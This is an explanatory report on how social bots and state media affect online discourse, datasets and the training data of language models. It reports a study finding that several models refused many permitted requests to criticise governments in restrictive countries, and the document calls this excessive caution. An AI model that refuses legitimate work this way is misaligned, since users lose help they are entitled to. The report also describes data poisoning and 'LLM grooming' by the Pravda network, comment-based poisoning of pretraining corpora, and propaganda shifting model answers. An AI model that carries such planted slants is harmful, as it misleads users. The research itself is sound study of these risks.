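In *The Spread of Low-Credibility Content by Social Bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) analysed 14 million tweets from 2016 and 2017 that linked to articles, looking for bots' influence on what spreads. Accounts that looked like bots were especially active just after an article from an unreliable source appeared, and often mentioned users with many followers. This could help an article spread, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it did. The researchers identified bots with Botometer, which can misclassify accounts, so some of the bots may have been people.

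For *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback and its partners collected posts in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia in October 2025. They divided each post's interactions by the account's follower count to adjust for audience size. On X, accounts that often spread misinformation received about ten times as many interactions per follower as credible accounts, up from four times in the first measurement. The ratio was about 11 on YouTube, nine on Facebook, four on Instagram and two on TikTok, with no significant difference on LinkedIn. The unreliable accounts on X were also gaining followers about 3.5 times as fast as credible ones.

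Science Feedback attributes the pattern to how platforms amplify content. But sensational posts may appeal to more people, and bought engagement would also raise the ratio. The figures do not separate these causes, so they cannot show how much of the advantage comes from bots.

Real users also spread much of this content. *Russia Weaponization of Canada's Far Right and Far Left* found that far fewer than 1% of accounts drove much of the pro-Russian traffic it studied on X, and classified 83.4% of the accounts amplifying that traffic as average Canadians. This classification is weak because it included anyone with fewer followers than the group's average. A few very popular accounts can pull the average above most accounts, and an undetected bot with few followers would also count as an average Canadian.

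### Who gets taken for a bot

Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign of 2016 may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Speculation about Russian interference fed doubts about whether Trump's victory was legitimate, and they think this mistrust may have made Americans readier to believe claims of voter fraud in 2020. They did not test this idea, but an operation could damage trust in this way without changing anyone's vote.

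Suspicions about bots usually go unrecorded, but some people look up accounts they suspect on the bot detector Botometer, which logs the checks. In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) analysed these logs. After removing bulk searches by researchers and software, Elmas had 1.18 million checks of about 835,000 accounts between September 2020 and June 2023.

Botometer's users mostly checked established accounts. The median checked account was almost four years old and had 591 followers, compared with two years and 154 followers for other active accounts. Names ending in a long string of digits, which many people regard as a sign of a bot, were only slightly more common among the checked accounts. Users checked accounts that posted about politics or cryptocurrency, or advertised something, far out of proportion to their numbers. They very rarely checked fans of Korean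 pop music, although these fans often post repetitively and in large volumes. This suggests that people react more to what an account promotes than to how automated it looks. But most of the checked accounts posted in English, so Botometer's users may have seen few posts about Korean pop.

Most of the suspected accounts also scored below 0.8 on Botometer, the usual threshold for a bot-like account. Only 16.5% reached it, while 31.5% scored 0.2 or lower. Botometer often flags humans as bots, so some of the 16.5% were probably people too.

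Suspicions were more accurate when several people suspected the same account. Elmas found 801 accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day. Their median score was 0.63, compared with 0.35 for all checked accounts. The platform had suspended 22.3% of them by August 2026, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts. Accounts that were mostly replying to others when a crowd checked them had lower scores, which suggests that some crowds were checking real people who argued a lot.

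Public figures may also influence which accounts people suspect of being bots. In early October 2022, Elon Musk asked his followers to vote on a peace plan for Ukraine and blamed a "bot attack" when they rejected it. Later that month, there was a burst of bot checks on Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts, including that of Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Zelensky who had publicly opposed the plan. Elmas connects the burst with Musk's accusation and with a renewed dispute between him and Ukrainian officials, but the logs do not record why anyone checked an account. Musk's own account, which scored 0.30, was checked by the most people, 217 on one day in August 2022, during his legal dispute with Twitter over bots.

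The logs record whom people suspected, but not whether they trusted other users less as a result. They also end in mid-2023, when convincing AI-written accounts were still fairly new. Elmas cites earlier research on public accusations, which found that Twitter users increasingly called other people bots to discredit them in political arguments. Such accusations can do harm even if there are few bots.

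In an August 2026 announcement about 200,000 Chinese accounts, X said that 200 of them had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". Stan (2026), in *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, reported that Linvill looked for their posts by searching a Clemson University archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. The search returned 90 posts, all from January, and he identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Many of the posts linked to local news about an electricity auction, while others carried AI-generated cartoons of data centre owners getting rich as families opened their power bills.

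Linvill concluded that "no real humans" had seen the posts, and he thinks X had probably suspended the accounts before they could gain followers. His search began with one hashtag and did not cover all 200 accounts. Some of the others may have had an audience, and X could settle the question by naming them.

X's announcement, by contrast, received 3.2 million views, and commentators used it to dismiss Americans who really did oppose data centres. The operation itself apparently reached nobody, and it had this effect mainly because of how X and others publicised it.

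Much the same happened to supporters of Germany's AfD in October 2026, after Ukrainian drones struck Yandex's data centres. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted a chart in which activity around the party fell by 30% and then 56%, and wrote that it would be telling if confirmed. The French newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim the next day. Lead Stories' *FAKE Chart Shows Future AfD Bot Activity Drop* (2026) found that the data were made up and the chart showed a prediction, not a recorded fall. Graphika found no such fall in AfD communities.

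## How polluted posts and pages get into datasets

Researchers, investors and AI developers build datasets from other people's posts and pages, including some polluted ones. A few very active bots can shift a measure of public mood built from tweets. Several rounds of cleaning remove most spam from training corpora but leave many state news articles. In one widely used corpus, state and public media supply 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl and almost 18% of all the Uyghur pages. Nobody has published a comparable figure for bot posts in the corpora behind commercial models.

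### How a few bots shift an average

To estimate public mood, companies have software score each post, for example from −1 for very negative to +1 for very positive, and then average the scores. Suppose 100 people each post once about a new law, with an average score of +0.2, and five bots each post 20 times, always at −0.6. The bots are 5% of the accounts but write half of the 200 posts:

average = (100 × 0.2 + 100 × (−0.6)) / 200 = −0.2

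The people mildly approve of the law, but the measure shows mild disapproval. Collecting ten times as many posts wouldn't help if bots wrote half of those too. Giving each account equal weight brings the average back to +0.16, but an operator can defeat that by spreading the same 100 posts over 100 fake accounts, which cost a few cents each.

Bots can also distort the measure without taking a side. If half the posts came from bots that always scored 0, a rise in people's mood from +0.2 to +0.6 would appear as a rise from +0.1 to +0.3. *Echoes of Automation* (2025), a study of Brazilian political tweets, found that bots had a narrower and steadier range of sentiment than humans. A feed full of such accounts would make the public look calmer than it is. However, the difference was clearest at low classification thresholds, where a detector is also most likely to mislabel people as bots.

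Akimitsu and Hounyo tested whether the mix of contributors affects how useful such an average is to investors. They compared Twitter sentiment from 2018 to 2024 about domestic and foreign companies listed in the United States, on the theory that the people who know a foreign firm best seldom post about it in English. In 78% of quarters, domestic firms whose sentiment swung more from day to day had larger stock losses in the following quarter. For foreign firms, this was true in only 48% of quarters.

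Among the stocks that attract the most trading by well-informed investors, accounts that post about the same stock more than once a day also made up a larger share of contributors for foreign firms (an estimated 17.0%) than for domestic ones (14.5%). These accounts include human specialists, so the percentages don't measure the share of bots. The study gives good reason to think that who posts affects the quality of the signal, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from bots.

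### What crawlers can collect

A training corpus usually starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Much of Facebook, Instagram and X is visible only after a login, so crawlers miss many posts by fake accounts. News sites, blogs and forums are mostly readable without a login.

Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Crawlers can ignore it, but the major ones generally respect it. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, checked these files on about 3,200 reputable news sites and 500 sites known for misinformation. Of the reputable sites, 60.0% disallowed at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023. Only 9.1% of the misinformation sites did. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation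 sites. A corpus can therefore become more polluted because better sources withdraw, even if nobody publishes more false material. However, the study counts sites rather than pages, and developers may get some reputable news through licences.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a public corpus made by cleaning Common Crawl, for pages from state media, meaning outlets that governments own, fund or heavily influence. These range from the BBC, which is editorially independent, to Russia's RT, which is not. Outlets under government control supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The share first jumped in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, and again from late 2024, mainly because independent broadcasters began to exclude crawlers.

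The 93% reflects the decline of independent state media more than growth in government-controlled news. State media of all kinds fell from 0.36% of English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Controlled outlets therefore rose from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from 0.22% to 0.01%. The controlled outlets' share was about twice as high in early 2017, when all state media reached 0.6%.

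These shares also depend on which outlets count as controlled. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, and the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, had just been reclassified from independent to controlled. With 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%. Their method counts outlets, so it misses state-scripted articles in commercial newspapers, which other researchers have found in Chinese-language corpora.

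### From saved pages to usable text

Commercial developers rarely publish how they clean crawled web data. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI documented the whole process for an open model in *Olmo 3* (2025). Common Crawl supplied 76% of the text in the model's main training stage.

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 Common Crawl releases | 252.6 billion |
| After filters for web address, length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases and language | 38.7 billion |
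| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Before this filtering, software has to extract the text from each page and discard menus and other clutter. This step can affect how many bot posts enter a dataset, because comment sections are one of the few places where those posts appear on the open web. Some developers leave out all comments, as *RefinedGAW* (2026) did for a corpus of German academic websites. Others use tools that keep many of them.

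Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment gets through the whole process. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl. In a simulation that touched no live website, they replaced the comments with test text and processed the pages with the extraction tool and filters used for Olmo 3. About 72% of the comments survived extraction, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed every filter:

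3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% = 0.13%

So about one crawled page in 750 would enter the corpus with the test comment attached. Developers discard most crawled pages, so these pages would make up a larger share of the finished corpus. The original comments passed the filters slightly more often, at 7.2%. The filters assess whole pages, so a comment's survival depends largely on the article above it. The study shows that a bot's comment could enter a corpus this way, but doesn't estimate how many comments already there came from bots.

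### What the filters drop

Simple rules about the form of a page did most of Olmo 3's filtering. Limits on length cut 40% of the documents, limits on symbols 22%, and limits on repetition within a page 13%. These rules catch crude automated material well, such as keyword lists, advertisements that repeat a phrase, and pages with a single line of text. A state news agency's article has a normal length and normal sentences, so these rules would not remove it.

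The filter for web addresses removed only 0.9%. It targets spam and pornography, so it would catch many sites like those that escort bots advertise, but it isn't designed to find propaganda. A few developers have gone further. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages whose developers blocked Russian outlets under EU sanctions and the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. They still found propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted that text into 200 topics and deleted those on geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. To their knowledge, nobody had filtered training data this way before. They acknowledge that they may also have removed some genuine public debate, and they have not tested whether the filtering changed the model's answers.

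Lists of known propaganda sites miss many pages that support propaganda narratives. For a 2026 paper in *SWARM* by Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, trained coders read 2,183 search results from January 2024 in nine languages and found that 388 supported a common pro-Kremlin narrative. A blocklist merged from four public sources caught only 35% of them. Of the 251 it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers.

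One was a commentary in the German newspaper taz arguing that sanctions on Russia had hurt Europe. A columnist can hold that view without any influence from the Russian government, so the 35% doesn't measure how much state propaganda a blocklist misses. It does show that a developer who wants to remove a narrative, rather than particular publishers, has to judge the text itself and will delete some sincere opinion along with the propaganda.

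### Language, quality and copies

Software then identifies the language of each page. Olmo 3 kept only English, which removes propaganda in every other language along with everything else. Developers of multilingual models keep those pages and sort them by language, and state media is a much larger presence in some languages than in English. Li and colleagues measured its share of all pages in the multilingual version of FineWeb:

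| Language | Pages from state media | Of those, from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

Controlled outlets supply about a tenth of all the Uyghur pages (the product of the two columns). Russian and Chinese state media publish far more, but state media's share is only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese because those languages have so much other text. High shares occur mostly in languages with little other text, and deleting the state pages would leave those languages with even less.

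A quality filter gives each remaining page a score. Olmo 3's developers trained theirs with chatbot conversations and clear answers to questions as examples of good text, and ordinary web pages as the contrast. Such a filter measures how closely a page's wording resembles the good examples and doesn't check facts or authorship. It should work against strings of slogans and clumsy spam, but a well-edited article from a state news agency, or a fluent page a bot wrote with a language model, can score as well as an honest page.

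Removing duplicates works well against campaigns that post the same text many times. If a thousand accounts publish identical paragraphs, a developer who compares the whole corpus keeps only one copy. About two-thirds of Olmo 3's filtered documents were exact copies of others, and *RefinedGAW* removed 86% of its extracted documents as duplicates. FineWeb's makers removed duplicates only within each crawl, so an article that Common Crawl saved in ten crawls could appear ten times. Li and colleagues found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, but only 58 million after they removed duplicates across the whole corpus.

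This step also misses translations and thorough paraphrases of an article, because the software compares sequences of words. Language models make both very cheap to produce.

Finally, developers decide how much of each kind of text to use. Olmo 3's mix gives extra weight to science and software. Within each topic, text with high quality scores can appear up to seven times, while the lowest-scoring text is left out (the bottom 40% in one example). Mixing therefore makes most bot posts, which are short and repetitive, less likely to be included, but it can include a polished article several times, no matter who wrote it.

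### Posts that platforms supply directly

Developers get some social media posts without crawling the web. Reddit has licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI since 2024, and Meta and X train their own models on public posts from their platforms. Platforms store these posts with the account name, time and votes, most of which text extraction removes from web pages. A developer who has this information could use a single rule to exclude everything AutoModerator posted on Reddit. The platform could also use its login records to exclude posts from suspicious accounts.

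Outsiders can't count the bots that remain in the posts developers receive, because those posts aren't published as a dataset. Platforms' published removal figures don't help much, since a platform may remove an account long after the account's posts have gone into a training set.

Reddit material also appears in the training data of open models. Questions and answers that software generated from Reddit posts made up 5.9% of the text in *Olmo 3*'s second training stage. Rewriting posts this way could hide the signs that a bot wrote them but keep their claims. When Graf and colleagues had an AI rewrite test comments, about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims survived, but cruder, unnatural strings of text did not.

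Bots can influence a dataset through their votes, even if none of their text enters it. OpenAI built WebText, a dataset used to train its early GPT models, from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. A later version supplied 22% of the training mix for GPT-3 (2020), according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*. Fake accounts could easily have supplied three upvotes, though nobody is known to have used them to get a page into the dataset.

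### The Pravda network

Pravda En was one of the sites that carried Storm-1516's video of a burning Trump mannequin. It belongs to the Pravda network, a group of websites that pose as news outlets and republish pro-Kremlin material. The network has been active since 2014 and has targeted more than 80 countries and regions. It relies heavily on machine translation, so it can publish one story in dozens of languages at almost no cost. The French agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024, calling it Portal Kombat.

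Bergmanis and colleagues, summarising several investigations, put the network at more than 190 websites and over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day. They write that its apparent aim was to flood training data, a practice called LLM grooming, rather than to reach human readers. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network's owners want to influence models. This can't have been the original purpose, because the network started eight years before ChatGPT, but it may be the purpose now. The owners have not explained their aims, and they may also want higher search rankings.

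Some Wikipedia editors have cited articles from the Pravda network. DFRLab and CheckFirst, a Finnish company that investigates disinformation, found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Almost four-fifths were on the Russian and Ukrainian versions, and 133 were on the English one. Developers usually strip the links when they add Wikipedia to a corpus, so the Pravda articles aren't included. But a claim that an editor took from one of them can remain in the text, and developers trust Wikipedia as a source. Chatbots have also cited the network's sites after a live search.

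### What DFRLab found in Common Crawl

In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reported that the entire Common Crawl archive contained 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site allows crawlers and gives them a full list of its pages, which makes it easy to copy. Even so, publishing in bulk did not guarantee a place in the archive, as the 2024 count shows.

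Each crawl covers roughly 2 billion pages. If a single crawl had collected all 40,000 articles, they would have made up 0.002% of it, or one page in 50,000. They were collected over a year of crawls, so the true share is smaller.

Most web pages have nothing to do with politics, so all web pages may be the wrong comparison. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled four open corpora and found that on average 5.4% of the documents leaned left or right. If a crawl had the same share, it would contain about 108 million such pages, and 40,000 articles would equal 0.04% of them. DFRLab expects the articles to skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is most plausible for narrow subjects that few other sites cover, but counting pages in an archive can't show that it has happened.

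A page's presence in a crawl doesn't prove that any model trained on it, since developers discard most of what they download. DFRLab looked for signs of actual use by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the original text. The model's training data end in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so the researchers had to test older material.

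The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times that year. By contrast, it reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Doppelgänger operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab concludes that being in Common Crawl is not enough for a page to get into a model.

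Meta's filters may well have removed the Doppelgänger pages, but the test can't establish that, because models can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Bergmanis and colleagues gave their own model the first half of each of 965 documents it had trained on, and its output came close to the second half in only 51 cases. Most of those were computer code or translations, which are more predictable than ordinary prose. Llama 3.1 405B is much larger and may memorise more, but its failure to recite an article is still weak evidence that the article was missing from its training data. The RT result is stronger evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long article word for word by chance. But the text may have reached Meta from another site that copied it.

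DFRLab also looked for the websites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that run news-like sites carrying Chinese state media. Common Crawl had saved many of the sites' pages, but the ones DFRLab checked contained no article text. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, which runs in a visitor's browser after the page opens. Common Crawl's crawler saves the page as the server first sends it and does not run JavaScript, so it missed the articles.

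The same firms' press releases were ordinary web pages, and they did get into the training data. Llama reproduced almost word for word a 2023 release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about its documentary on the Iraq War. It also generated the phone numbers and web addresses of companies that had paid the firms to publish their announcements.

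## What state media and low-quality posts in training data do to models

Governments that control their press can affect what language models write about them, even if they have no say over the company that builds the model. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence, tracing Chinese state text from a web corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots in six linked studies. There is no comparable evidence for bots. The closest is a 2025 experiment in which models trained on short, popular tweets got worse at reasoning, but it did not examine whether bots had written the tweets.

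### State wording across the Chinese web

China's central government sometimes directs newspapers to print articles it has scripted. Waight and colleagues searched for wording from state-scripted and officially approved articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl. They used 530,694 scripted newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries officially approved news.

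Their software compared sequences of five words and counted a page as a match if enough of them overlapped. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64% of the Chinese corpus, matched state articles. The rate was similar for pages about football or the weather, but was 3% to 24% for pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Most of the matches were shared passages, not full reprints.

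Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, and one for reading novels. The researchers think this is mainly because standard official wording spreads across the Chinese internet, often without coordination. A developer who blocked every government and news site on their incomplete list would therefore have missed most of the matches. This spread also helps explain why Li and colleagues, who counted pages by outlet in a different corpus, found that state media supplied just 0.2% of the Chinese pages.

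The study's most quoted comparison is that matches with state wording were 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That exaggerates the difference. CulturaX's makers removed duplicates, so some Wikipedia text may survive only as a copy on another site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12.

### What commercial models can recite

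The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude don't publish their training data, and they could have filtered out state text. To look for signs that the models had trained on it, Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially distinctive of state text. They gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorised if less than about 40% of the ending's characters had to change for the two to match.

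Three GPT models and two Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. They did no better on phrases typical of other Chinese web pages, so they had memorized the state phrases at least as well as ordinary online Chinese.

These percentages don't measure how much of the training data came from the state, because the researchers deliberately chose repeated phrases, which models are most likely to memorise. Official slogans also appear in speeches and notices, so a model can complete one without having seen any particular article. The team therefore also tested three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed. The models could reproduce some of those too, which is better evidence that whole articles were in the training data.

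### What happened when a model learned from scripted news

A model can memorise a text without reflecting its point of view in its answers. The ideal test would be to train a large commercial model with and without the state text, but that would be extremely expensive, and the companies' methods are secret. Waight and colleagues instead used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text.

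The researchers continued training a Llama model in three versions, each on different Chinese text. One was trained on scripted news, and another on unscripted state-controlled news matched to the first set by topic, year and length. The third was trained on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three then received the same training in following English instructions. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with those of a Llama model trained without the extra Chinese text.

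After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government in almost 80% of comparisons. This figure measures how often its answers were more favourable, not by how much. The change could be large, at least after 64,000 articles. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages both described it as autocratic, while the version trained on scripted news called it a democratic country that "fully reflects people's democracy".

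Even ordinary Chinese pages made the model somewhat more favourable to Beijing, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. Scripted state news had the largest effect, and other state news fell in between. The two kinds of news covered similar topics, so the difference between them probably comes from how the scripted articles were written. The effect was strongest in Chinese but carried over to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, which both share some written characters with Chinese.

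In the experiment, the scripted news came in a concentrated block near the end of training, and models are influenced more by what they learn last. In commercial training, such articles are scattered among billions of other pages. The 80% result therefore shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but it doesn't measure how much such news has changed those of ChatGPT or Claude.

### The same question in Chinese and English

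If commercial models have learned from Chinese state text, they should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing the language of the original prompt. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, which is indistinguishable from chance, so the model was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

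The researchers then used AI judges to compare more models on a larger set of questions. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The larger model from each company had the higher percentage. GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Opus judged the Claude models, but correcting the results with human ratings made little difference.

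Researchers had written all these questions, and real users might ask about politics differently. The team therefore repeated the test with 822 questions from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared in exchange for free access, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and every model again answered more favourably in Chinese.

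The team estimates that only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat began with a request about Chinese politics. In half of the political requests they examined, users asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work. State wording in those answers could end up in documents that carry the user's name.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

Waight and colleagues also tested whether the pattern extended beyond China. They chose 37 countries, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Denmark, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language. Much of the political text a model can learn from in such a language probably comes from that country's media. They asked roughly 134 questions per country in both English and the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index.

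In countries with less press freedom, the models' answers were more likely to favour the government when they were in the national language. In the countries with the freest press, answers differed little between languages or were slightly less favourable in the national language.

This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, but the team ruled out two simple explanations. One is that the English-language press is unusually hostile to authoritarian governments, but the pattern was much the same when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English, with an exception for one model. The other is that some languages produce more positive answers about any country, but questions about the United States and China in the same languages did not show the same trend.

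### What the six studies leave open

The argument depends on all six studies because each has a weakness that another helps to offset. The corpus search can't show what data companies trained on, and the phrase test can't show that the text changed any answers. The Llama experiment shows a change in a small open model. The language comparisons show a difference between languages in commercial models but don't prove its cause. The questions from users make it less likely that the researchers' wording caused this difference, and the comparison across 37 countries makes it less likely that the cause is peculiar to China.

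Together they make a good case that media control affects commercial models, but they don't separate the effects of propaganda from those of censorship. A government that bans criticism leaves less of it online for a model to learn from, even if developers remove every scripted article. Waight and colleagues count both as media control, so this doesn't weaken their main claim. But it limits what filtering can fix, because deleting propaganda from training data doesn't restore criticism that nobody was allowed to publish.

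Companies also shape models' political answers after the main stage of training. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Meta's Oversight Board tested ten commercial models. On average, the models refused 34% of requests to criticise governments in five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% in five freer countries. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to produce flyers criticising the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarchy. This looks more like excessive caution about foreign laws than a viewpoint absorbed from state news. Two of the models refused none of these requests, so developers can avoid the problem.

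### What newer models do

The *Nature* paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and the commercial models it tested are now obsolete. The researchers therefore reran the phrase test, the Chinese-English comparison and the cross-country test on newer models. *Model Audit*, on the paper's companion website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

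A model can show little difference between languages and still be biased. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was more favourable to China in Chinese than in English in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers already praised the Chinese political system. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore also compared models with one another in the same language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both.

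*Cross-National Audit* found that the link with press freedom also persisted, but it now left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions in the cross-country test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost a quarter of those in the comparison of Chinese and English. If these were the most sensitive questions, the results may not represent how the models handle sensitive topics.

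*Memorization Evidence* also reports that newer models completed more of the state phrases, which fits earlier findings that larger models memorise more. However, some of the increase may come from a change in method. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and allowed them longer answers, which gave the software more text to search for a match.

These reruns show that the gap has persisted across several generations of models. They are less useful for identifying its cause, because outsiders still can't inspect most of these models' training data.

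### Why media control is a different problem from bots

The state text in these studies came from newspapers and an official app. Bots may have copied some of it to other sites, but the researchers did not identify who posted the matching pages. Their results therefore support a claim about state-controlled media, but they do not show that covert bots have biased ChatGPT.

State media can influence AI models without anyone intending it to. The scripted articles date from 2012 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT, and China's government had obvious reasons to want human readers to see them. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence language models in the past. On that evidence, the text is pollution, not data poisoning. The researchers expect governments to try in future, now that the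 effect is known.

Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution will influence models most if it publishes a lot, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other text and is spoken mostly in one country. A government that controls its national press can meet all three conditions. Waight and colleagues also found signs of the same effect with official vaccination advice, so the text doesn't have to be propaganda.

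A covert bot network is usually less able to influence a model. If it poses as American voters, its posts compete with an enormous amount of other English text, and login pages and deduplication keep many of them out of training corpora. It also can't stop newspapers from criticising the government behind it. A network that worked in a language with few web pages could have more influence, but these studies did not test that.

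### Training models on popular tweets

Low-quality posts could also make a model less capable without changing its politics. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* with a million public Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023. "Brain rot" is a popular term for the mental effects of consuming too much trivial online content. The experiment used posts that nobody had written to sabotage a model, whereas in some other experiments researchers plant hidden triggers in the training data.

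The researchers sorted the posts in two ways. In the first, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. In the second, GPT-4o-mini labelled conspiracy theories, clickbait, repetitive promotion and boasts about luxury lifestyles as junk, and factual or thoughtful posts as high quality. Human reviewers agreed with 76% of its labels in a sample. Each training set contained about 1.22 million tokens.

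Xing and colleagues continued training four small open models, Llama 3 8B and three Qwen models, on these sets, then gave each the same short training in following instructions. Across the four models, both kinds of junk lowered scores for reasoning and for finding information in long texts, compared with the control posts. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B with posts sorted by length and engagement.

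| Test | Before training on tweets | No junk | 20% junk | 50% junk | All junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions answered correctly, with step-by-step reasoning (%) | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 57.2 |
| Finding and using information in long texts (score out of 100) | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 71.0 |
| Risk of complying with harmful requests (score out of 100, lower is safer) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 88.8 |

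Training on tweets without any junk also made the model slightly worse, so the fair comparison is between a model trained on these control posts and one trained on junk. On the science questions, the control model scored 72.1% and the junk model 57.2%. The junk model often answered without reasoning first, which accounted for 84% of its mistakes.

The results for mixtures are the most relevant to real training data. When a fifth of the text was junk, all three scores were almost the same as with none. Sorting posts by content had even weaker effects. A model trained only on posts with junk content answered 67.7% of the science questions correctly, but replacing a fifth of those posts with high-quality ones raised this to 77.6%, slightly above the score with no junk. The choice of posts barely affected safety in this version. The risk score rose from 61.4 to 83.8 with high-quality posts and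 to 84.4 with junk.

The paper also reports that junk gave models "dark traits", but the results are too erratic to show much about the effect of junk. Junk raised Llama's psychopathy score on a multiple-choice personality test from 2.2 to 75.7, but the control posts alone raised it to 39.7. The scores for several traits also moved up and down as the share of junk increased.

A post's popularity mattered separately from its length. Junk lowered the science score by 16.6 points when the researchers sorted posts only by popularity, and by 10.0 when they sorted only by length. The number of likes can't affect a model trained only on the text, so popular posts must differ from ignored ones in subject or style. The experiment doesn't identify which difference lowered the score.

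### Whether the damage can be repaired

Xing and colleagues tried to restore the Llama model that had been trained only on short, popular posts. They trained it on up to 50,000 instruction-following examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Separately, they trained it further on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text, which helped less. The junk had lowered the model's scores by 20 points on the science questions and 22.9 points on long texts. The best repaired models were still 17.3 and 9 points below the original, so the repair recovered very little of the loss on science but more than half of the loss on long texts.

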